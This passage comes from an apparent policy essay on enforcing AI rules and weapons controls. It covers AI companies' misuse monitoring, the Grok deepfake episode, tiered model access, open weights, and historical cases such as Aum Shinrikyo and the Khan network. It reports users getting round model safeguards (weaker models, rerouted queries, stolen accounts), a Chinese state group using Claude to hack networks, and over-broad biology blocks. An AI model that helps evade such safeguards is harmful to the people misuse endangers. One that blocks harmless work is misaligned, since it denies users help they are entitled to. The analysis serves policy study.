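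It seems sensible to put the duty on the model's maker, who can decide who gets access and when. But the safeguards work best against a single harmful request. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that they are much weaker when a malicious user breaks a plan into steps that each look harmless, and that outside evaluations at set intervals may miss misuse that develops between them. The signatories of the open letter Uuk describes add that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. The Danish tax audits suggest that they are right to worry, since people evaded far more tax on income that no third party reported.

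### Five complaints about millions of models

Ordinary users might help enforce the Act by reporting models that seem to break it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, at the University of Passau, looked for signs of this on Hugging Face. They searched for mentions of the AI Act in more than 4 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), over a million discussions and 73 million notes on changes, and two people classified the results by hand. The data covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine.

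Only 1,394 cards (0.033% of the total) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of these, 1,129, claimed compliance or said who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two that did not explain how the owner had complied. Some passed the responsibility to whoever downloaded the model. Nine cards said the Act did not apply, and the owner of one mistook the guideline of 10²³ operations for a threshold in the Act.

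Developers who don't mention the Act aren't necessarily breaking the law. The rules for general-purpose models impose no duties on the developers of many of these repositories, and a company may handle compliance with its lawyers instead of announcing it on a web page. The search also missed anyone who met a requirement without naming the Act.

Of the 41 discussions that mentioned the Act, 15 alleged a violation, and one user started 10 of those. People reported this user as spam in three cases, and repository owners hid two of the discussions. Other users made only five complaints, on a platform with about 5.5 million public repositories. Four were about licences or copyright, and one was about a model's ethics.

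Although users can see when a model has no licence, they usually can't see what somebody does with it after downloading it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face automatically check for missing documentation. These checks could help careless developers, but a malicious developer could pass them by supplying the documentation.

### Clearview ignores the fines

European regulators have already had a long fight with Clearview AI, an American company that wouldn't comply. Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media without asking the people in them. It sells police a search engine that matches a picture of a stranger to those photographs.

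Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting their residents' data and to delete what it had. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, but the privacy group noyb reviewed the cases in October 2025 and said the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no office or customers in the EU.

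Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because Clearview's customers were foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back, leaving the fine in dispute more than three years after it was imposed.

The orders did not shrink the database either. Clearview advertised about 3 billion images in early 2020 and more than 30 billion by the time of the Dutch decision. But its customers in Europe did change. Sweden's data-protection authority fined the country's own police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. Regulators can easily find and fine a police force, and it can't ignore a court in its own country. Taking action against customers helped close the European market, although police elsewhere could still search a database that included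 Europeans' faces.

Clearview conceded more in the United States, where courts could enforce rulings against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company. That stake was then worth an estimated $50 million. But Clearview kept selling to police, and that September it won a contract worth up to $9.2 million with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

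Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that build facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, but a larger fine is no easier to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Threatening individuals may work better. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, and noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Charges there could make it risky for a manager to travel to Europe.

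### Sexual deepfakes

The makers of non-consensual sexual images are harder to find than Clearview. "Nudify" services use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and many of their operators hide their names. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. By the following June, his office said that 10 were offline or no longer accessible in California. One company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. This was a good result for one city, but a site that blocks California may still serve users elsewhere.

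The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act does not ban the software that makes the images. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to comply. Victims can therefore get an image removed without knowing who made it.

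From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act will also ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. It is too early to tell what difference this will make.

The largest scandal involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress women and children in photographs. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations. X first limited some of the image tools to paying users, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes.

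X and xAI had offices, staff and customers to lose, and they announced changes within weeks. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it produced sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts, including when they said the person had not consented. This looks more like a firm testing how little it can do than one ignoring the law outright, and a regulator would need to keep checking the product to tell which it is.

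### The offender or the supplier?

MrDeepFakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, with about 650,000 members. It closed in May 2025 without a regulator winning a case against it. A notice on the site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue. It said the site would not relaunch, but didn't name the provider or explain why it had withdrawn. Journalists had been investigating who ran the site, and days after it closed they named a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure, so legal pressure or fear of exposure may have played a part.

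Closing the site removed an audience and a library that its operator had taken years to build, but the software remained and the users could go elsewhere. Police seizures of booters also left the software and users in place, but many booters came back within hours because their operators still had what they needed. A supplier's refusal probably has a longer effect when the supplier holds something the operator can't replace, such as the only copy of the data.

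Most suppliers have been less decisive. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or related services to 62 of them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 nudify apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. The two companies removed dozens after the group told them. Both already had rules against such apps but hadn't enforced them. Regulators can reach gatekeepers more easily than anonymous operators, but somebody still has to check that gatekeepers enforce their rules.

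Payment firms may have the most leverage over sites that need income. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing AI image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. It said the change was necessary to keep talking to potential payment partners. No court had ordered the ban, which covered thousands of models at once. Prosecutors would have needed years to achieve the same result through individual cases.

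But users had saved copies of the model files. Within two months, 404 Media reported that people had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, often with labels that no longer identified the people depicted.

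## Misuse caught by AI companies, and models no company controls

Civitai could remove models from its own site but had no control over the copies people had already saved. A company that keeps its weights private has much more control, because every request has to go through its computers.

### How a company watches its users

The first check is usually automatic. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, looks for signs of misuse such as malware or work on dangerous viruses and can block an answer before the user sees it. Google uses classifiers on its Gemini models, builds further protections into the models themselves and disables malicious accounts.

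People then investigate suspicious accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators review what a user was doing, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use their findings to strengthen the company's safeguards. They also share information with the authorities and other AI companies.

AI companies learn of some misuse from outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write material for a local radio station. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. Anthropic's own systems had presumably missed the operation or not recognised what it was.

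AI companies can see more than most gatekeepers. A firm that sells shell companies sees an email and a bank sees a payment, but an AI company may see someone drafting the plan. Anthropic points out that a social network usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas the company whose model writes the posts can notice it earlier. This monitoring requires software, and sometimes staff, to examine honest customers' conversations too.

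### What the bans achieved

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that in mid-September the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

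Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed, but it was long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed. Ten days is also slow compared with the attacks. In one breach Anthropic described the following year, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours.

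The ban cut the group off from Claude but not from the networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its network access on to other teams. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source security programs, which it could presumably use with a different model.

The 2026 cases show a similar range of results:

| Case | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
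| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success | Still had simulation software that didn't need Claude |
| Platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service | Served dozens of researchers, some at military institutes | Operator regained access within days |
| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | Published at least 8,913 articles, with few real readers | No return reported |
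| Alibaba's effort to copy Claude's abilities | Sent up to 3 million requests a day | Quickly moved to a second set of accounts |

The Yemeni case shows how late detection can be. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and within hours of the failed launch the engineers went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic found them through an internal investigation and banned them. The ban took away a capable programming tool that they had been using in place of human software engineers, but they kept the software they already had.

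In the virology case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application before anyone at Anthropic investigated. The application was for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help with vaccines. But the platform's operator knowingly broke the company's access rules. His platform was already sending a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse, and after the bans he changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. His users could therefore turn to other models, much as the booter customers had moved to another site.

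In 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts used in two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians controlled a fake research organisation in Latin America. OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5 on a six-level scale of reach, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). So the campaign had already reached a wide audience when OpenAI banned its accounts.

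The ban may not have hurt the organisation much either, because the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the organisation's published work seemed to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Those employees could continue their work without ChatGPT, even if the internal reports took longer to write.

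Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probable Russian operation had returned and was using ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI sometimes tries to stop banned users from returning. When it banned a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

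Even a ban that lasts only a few days has some value, because it takes the company little effort and gives investigators another chance to identify the user each time they return. Bans work best against people who depend on one company's model and haven't yet done their damage, like the agency with the fake news sites. They do much less to stop a state that has other models, its own staff and access to its victims' networks.

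### What the threat reports can't show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered, which takes more skill.

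The share of users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic believes attackers have become more dangerous, which may be true. The rise could also partly reflect better detection of serious attackers or fuller records about them, because Anthropic chose these 832 cases from a larger number of bans for having enough detail to analyse.

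Nobody knows how many malicious users the company missed. It missed about 90 if the 832 accounts were 90% of the total, but about 7,500 if they were only 10%. The same problem prevented Epoch from determining the number of smuggled chips, and publishing more cases won't solve it. Outsiders could make a better estimate by planting test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and counting how many the company catches, much as GAO did with its fake buyers of radioactive material.

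Companies also choose what to publish, and they have reasons to make themselves look vigilant. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models. But its 2026 report includes much that could embarrass the company, such as Claude's work for the Yemeni weapons engineers. Outside sources also support parts of the report. In July, Microsoft had already described the methods behind one Russian espionage operation, and All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was behind the African propaganda.

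The worst gap in monitoring is that, after a user's account closes, the company can't see what that person does with a competitor's model or a downloaded one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that criminals have given up or that they have switched to other models.

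### One model, two kinds of customer

A company can also decide in advance who gets a model's most dangerous abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic began selling one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, has safeguards that pass questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

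The November release kept this arrangement but opened Mythos to more applicants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. The programmes resemble the gun permits that seemed to reduce homicides, because somebody approves the customer before the sale. They go further than the basic identity checks that researchers have proposed for cloud customers, because applicants must also have a suitable purpose.

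The safeguards also block some honest users. Anthropic said in June that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average but sometimes caught harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce these false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. By the company's revised standard, then, about six in seven of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary.

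Some evidence suggests that the safeguards hold back determined users. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so he used the company's weakest ones for weeks, and Anthropic judged that they gave him mostly clerical help. But the safeguards did little to stop two other researchers, who were redesigning venoms and toxins. The classifiers are meant mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and they can't distinguish an expert developing a painkiller from one developing a poison. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

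Those programmes will attract thieves. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get hold of an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in one four-day period. It never got the model, but it stole some companies' access to models already on sale. The failure is encouraging, but a foreign intelligence service would have more time and better people, and could apply through an organisation that looks respectable. Anthropic could test how easily that works by having someone submit fake applications.

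### Once the weights are public

None of these measures applies to an open-weight model that somebody runs on his own machine.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best private ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index of many benchmarks. The estimate is more than a year old, and benchmark scores don't show how useful a model is to a criminal. If the estimate is roughly right, a criminal whom a company refuses to help with some new ability can wait a few months for an open-weight model that has it, unless the makers of open-weight models leave that ability out.

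Some of the catching up may come from distilling the private models, which means training another model to imitate their answers. Anthropic first disclosed unauthorised distillation of Claude in February 2026, and says it has since detected further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. By Anthropic's account, the largest offender was Alibaba, which made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July and used the results to train its Qwen models, many of which it publishes. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the copied answers concern them, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over.

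Evidence about which models criminals use is patchy. Security Affairs' *Google*, which summarises Google's research, reports that most attackers can't build their own models and rely on established services such as Gemini. Xanthorox, a product on the criminal market, was advertised as a private custom AI but ran on commercial and open-source tools. This is consistent with what AI companies observe, though they observe only their own customers.

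Investigators do find open-weight models when they examine attacks rather than accounts. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were using malware that calls on AI while it runs. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* reports at least five families of such malware, which use models including Gemini and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had also been running a model on his own network alongside Claude.

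The best evidence that bad actors still find private models more useful than open-weight ones is the effort they put into getting access. A political hacker in Europe ran a month-long campaign entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers and got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. Alibaba, which makes some of the best free models in the world, used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Neither would have gone to this trouble if a downloaded model had worked as well. Like the high prices of smuggled chips, this effort suggests that the restrictions hinder bad actors, though the advantage of private models will shrink if open-weight ones keep catching up.

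### Should developers publish the weights?

The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can undo it. If Anthropic learns that Claude can help with a new kind of weapon, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. The biosecurity experts who expected safeguards to make a catastrophic epidemic much less likely assumed that the most capable models would stay proprietary.

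Supporters of restriction also value delay. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives cyber defenders early access to the company's most capable models so that they can fix important software before attackers have equally good tools. A head start of a few months may be enough to repair many of the flaws such a model finds, but defenders would lose it if the weights were published on the first day.

Opponents reply that restriction concentrates power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued in 2023 that strict controls on models would leave the most powerful ones in the hands of a few organisations. For example, under tiered access, Anthropic decides which organisations have a good enough reason to use Mythos, and it doesn't serve some countries at all. A hospital in one of those countries has to defend itself without Claude, even though criminals there may be using it through stolen accounts.

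Defenders may also have good reasons to run a model themselves. A company investigating a break-in might not want to send confidential files to an outside firm, and a report from Anthropic supports that caution. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while letting the customers believe they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One engineer's requests included working passwords and keys belonging to several major Chinese companies. If he had run an open-weight model on his own hardware, those secrets would not have had to go to Moonshot or Anthropic.

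An American ban on open weights would also leave the Chinese models available and would mostly stop American developers from publishing theirs. This is the most persuasive form of the backfire argument.

For fraud and ordinary hacking, the opponents probably have the better case. Capable models are already free, defenders can use them too, and most of the harm from any one attack is recoverable. The argument changes if a model could help a moderately skilled person cause a pandemic. One user would then be enough to start one, and defenders with the same model could not quickly make enough vaccine for everyone.

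It is hard for developers to know which kind of model they have before they publish it. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help an expert with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this with confidence about its current models. If open-weight models are only months behind, their developers will soon face the same uncertainty, if they don't already, and they will have to decide whether to publish knowing that they can't add safeguards later.

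### The Binance theft

A bad actor may not need to train, download or even subscribe to an AI model. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Binance says the hack involved a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

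The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and reports that the operation began in June. On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, who runs a security company that sells software for detecting suspicious video calls, told the newspaper of the other steps that "none of it required a model". His business gives him an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his description of the attack fits Binance's.

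Licences for AI developers, limits on chip exports and restrictions on open weights would not have prevented this theft. Account monitoring by an AI company might not have helped much either, because any outside company hosting the model behind Binance's tool would have seen requests from a legitimate customer. Binance was better placed to notice the misuse and to limit what the tool could access.

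Segal's cheapest suggestion, which doesn't involve AI, is that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report running a suspicious file during a job interview. Such employees have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the file means admitting that they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance.

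## Groups and states that set out to evade weapons controls

Unlike the Binance thieves, who wanted money, the people most relevant to the worst fears about AI want to kill on a large scale. Governments have spent decades trying to keep weapons of mass destruction away from them. The best-documented attempts to evade these controls involve a doomsday cult, a smuggling network and two governments that broke treaties they had signed.

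### A cult with a billion dollars

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He came to preach that the apocalypse was inevitable and that his followers should hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and assets of roughly $1 billion, a Japanese government estimate quoted in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Its recruits included physicists, doctors, an organic chemist, police officers and soldiers. Most of the cults and lone attackers on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list would have far fewer resources.

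Even so, Aum failed with biological weapons. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and attacked several targets without making anyone ill. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes much of this failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The head of the programme had trained in virology and had little feel for working with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* blames the cult's paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

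Fear of the authorities hampered Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program. The cult avoided ordering bacteria from the collections that supply laboratories, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain. If so, the risk of being traced through those suppliers helped to stop a biological attack, even though they never refused the cult an order.

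The police had a similar effect by accident. In autumn 1990 they arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The cult took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and didn't return to biological weapons until 1992. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study based on interviews with cult members, called the policing "remarkably lax". But *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) reports that he also found occasional police action made Aum shelve its programmes several times.

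Aum's case suggests that even fanatics can sometimes be deterred. Its leaders expected the world to end, but the chance of early detection still influenced what they did because they did not want to lose their factories before using them.

### Four months of meetings

Aum had more success with the nerve agent sarin. It released the gas in Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it attacked five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died and more than 5,800 were injured, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020.

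The police had strong evidence against the cult well before the second attack:

- In early August 1994 they learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. They also learned that the Matsumoto victims included a judge who was hearing a case about the cult.
- On 16 November a police laboratory reported traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum site.
- On 25 November the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's premises within two to three months.
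- On 15 December senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature.
- On 1 January 1995 a national newspaper, the Yomiuri Shimbun, put the soil results on its front page.
- On 17 March the police effectively settled on 22 March for the search, two days too late.

Takashi Kakimi, who ran the bureau, explained the delay in interviews and in a 2025 book. The police planned to use two kidnapping cases as grounds for a search, but didn't think they had enough evidence to arrest suspects in either. Raiding a suspected sarin plant was also dangerous. A review of the book, *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, explains that Tokyo's police had the people and equipment for a large operation, but no jurisdiction until Aum abducted a man in the capital on 28 February. Lawyers who opposed the cult say the police had ignored years of complaints because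 Aum was legally a religion. In The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), Kakimi said he felt responsible for "our indecision".

Japan's institutions therefore had powers that they mostly did not use. Kidnapping and murder were already crimes, and the police searched the cult's premises two days after the subway attack under the same laws they had before it. But a raid in November might also have gone badly. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, Asahara ordered the subway attack to head off a raid he expected. The Senate investigators found that soldiers in the cult had warned it of the police's plans. Enforcement against such groups has to take away their means of attack quickly, because a visible but slow investigation gives them a reason to strike first.

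No American law-enforcement or intelligence agency saw Aum as dangerous before the subway attack, even though the cult was trying to buy from companies in the United States. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that some of these companies grew suspicious and the sales fell through, while others didn't ask the right questions or didn't care. The shell-company researchers found a similar mixture of caution and indifference.

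Japan now requires Aum's successor groups to report on themselves. In September 2025 a government commission extended restrictions on the activities of the main one, Aleph, for another six months because its reports were inadequate, according to The Japan Times' *Japan to keep restricting Aum Shinrikyo successor group's activities* (2025). A reporting duty can therefore be useful even against a group that doesn't comply, provided that the authorities already know who the group is.

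### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s. He took home a list of about a hundred suppliers and stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, then turned his purchasing network into a business that sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya agreed in 1997 to pay about $100 million for a complete bomb-making factory.

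Export controls obstructed Khan less than they should have. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) explains that most Western countries controlled centrifuges and their major parts, but few of the basic components. Dutch officials asked two companies not to send 6,200 unfinished parts to Pakistan, but they had no specific ban to invoke, and the companies sent the parts anyway. Later the network gave false names for the final buyer, moved work to countries with weak export laws, including Malaysia, and repackaged the goods in Dubai. Two decades later, several of the alleged AI-chip schemes also ran through Malaysia.

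Prosecution was a weak deterrent. Most of the middlemen in Khan's 1990s network had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan. After the network collapsed, prosecutors charged about fifteen people in eight countries, and by 2007 the sentences ranged from fines to seven years in prison. Pakistan pardoned Khan within a day of his televised confession in February 2004 and put him under house arrest.

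Lack of information was not the main problem. Dutch intelligence was monitoring Khan before he left the Netherlands, but American officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until 2001, said in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) that the United States could have stopped the network "at any time" but chose to wait. Other officials thought the intelligence was too limited to act on. The United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, first against the Soviet Union and then against al-Qaeda.

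Khan sold Libya the plans for a nuclear warhead while British and American intelligence agencies were watching him. Libya received the plans in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and identified Libya as a suspected customer. The network noticed the surveillance in 2002 and began destroying its records, so investigators could not establish whether anyone else had bought the plans.

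In October 2003 American and Italian authorities diverted a German ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts were the fourth shipment from the A.Q. Khan network's Malaysian factory. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programmes, and foreign teams came to dismantle some 500 tons of nuclear equipment. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) explains that the seizure proved to the Libyans how much Western governments knew and made concealment harder during negotiations. But Muammar Gaddafi had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s, and his son had approached British intelligence seven months before the seizure. The seizure probably hastened a decision that Libya was already moving towards.

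Libya was also far from having a bomb. Much of its equipment had barely been unpacked, and it lacked the expertise to use it. Khan's other customers were more capable. Iran developed at least ten models of centrifuge from the drawings and samples it received, and North Korea built a plant with about 2,000 machines. By the time the authorities closed the network, both countries could continue without it.

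In April 2004 the scandal led the UN Security Council to pass Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to control exports of related materials. The resolution also covers transit and financing, but APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* points out that it set no deadline. Malaysia did not pass a law until 2010. That law sets a minimum prison sentence of five years. In 2011 the committee that monitors the resolution still saw much work to do (United Nations, 2011).

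### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A British draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. At the end of 1971, months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was in breach from the day the treaty came into force in March 1975.

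Much of the programme was hidden inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation whose official work included vaccines and crop protection. Even its own scientists could be slow to understand its purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik accepted a laboratory with an unlimited budget and 400 staff in 1974, and only realised he was working on weapons once it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). He defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and gave Western intelligence its first major breakthrough.

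The programme continued for a time after it was exposed. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, and Soviet officials wrote a false reply. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected as well, delivered it to the deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). Pasechnik's institute carried on under a new director.

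This is the best historical support for Koonin's fear that a secretive state will sign a treaty and cheat. The convention restrained the Soviet Union very little, though it gave other governments grounds to complain once they had evidence. It is unclear whether inspections would have worked. An inspector at Pasechnik's institute would have seen a civilian laboratory with plausible civilian projects, and an inspector trying to tell what a data centre is computing would face a similar problem.

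### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq's nuclear programme lets us compare weak and strong inspections in the same country. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its main nuclear research centre twice a year. But the inspectors visited only the facilities Iraq had declared, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). A former inspector told PNNL, an American government laboratory, that Iraq could use the inspected buildings for other work between the April and November visits. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agency discovered that Iraq had built a parallel set of nuclear facilities nearby.

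The UN Security Council then imposed much tougher inspections, with access to undeclared sites. When inspectors returned in late 2002 after a four-year absence, they followed up the intelligence leads they received and found nothing. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, recalls in *The Age of Deception* telling the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American and British leaders didn't accept this and invaded Iraq, and their own investigators later found no revived programme either.

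The change can't all be due to inspections, because Iraq had also lost a war and was under severe sanctions. Few governments would accept such intrusion without similar pressure. The IAEA applied some of what it learned in Iraq to other countries through the 1997 Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. But states can decline to sign it, and Malaysia had not signed when Khan's network was manufacturing there.

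| Case | What it needed from others | Which response affected it | What delayed or stopped it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Supplies, recruits, freedom from searches | Enforcement, often for unrelated crimes | Lack of skill, fear of raids and traceable purchases | Police had evidence but didn't search in time |
| Khan network | Workshops, shippers, countries with weak laws | Export controls, monitoring by intelligence agencies | The 2003 seizure, Libya's cooperation | Early prosecutions, and waiting while designs spread |
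| Soviet programme | Mainly its own scientists' silence | A compliance-based treaty | Defectors, then foreign pressure | The treaty had no inspections |
| Iraq before 1991 | Foreign equipment | Monitoring of declared sites | War | Inspectors didn't look elsewhere |
| Iraq after 1991 | Foreign equipment, despite sanctions | Monitoring of undeclared sites too | Inspections, sanctions and military defeat | Governments disbelieved the inspectors |

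### The cases nobody hears about

The table includes only cases that somebody exposed. It leaves out any state that hid a programme successfully, so it may make institutions look better at detection than they are. Nobody outside Russia knows what three of its military biological sites have done since 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

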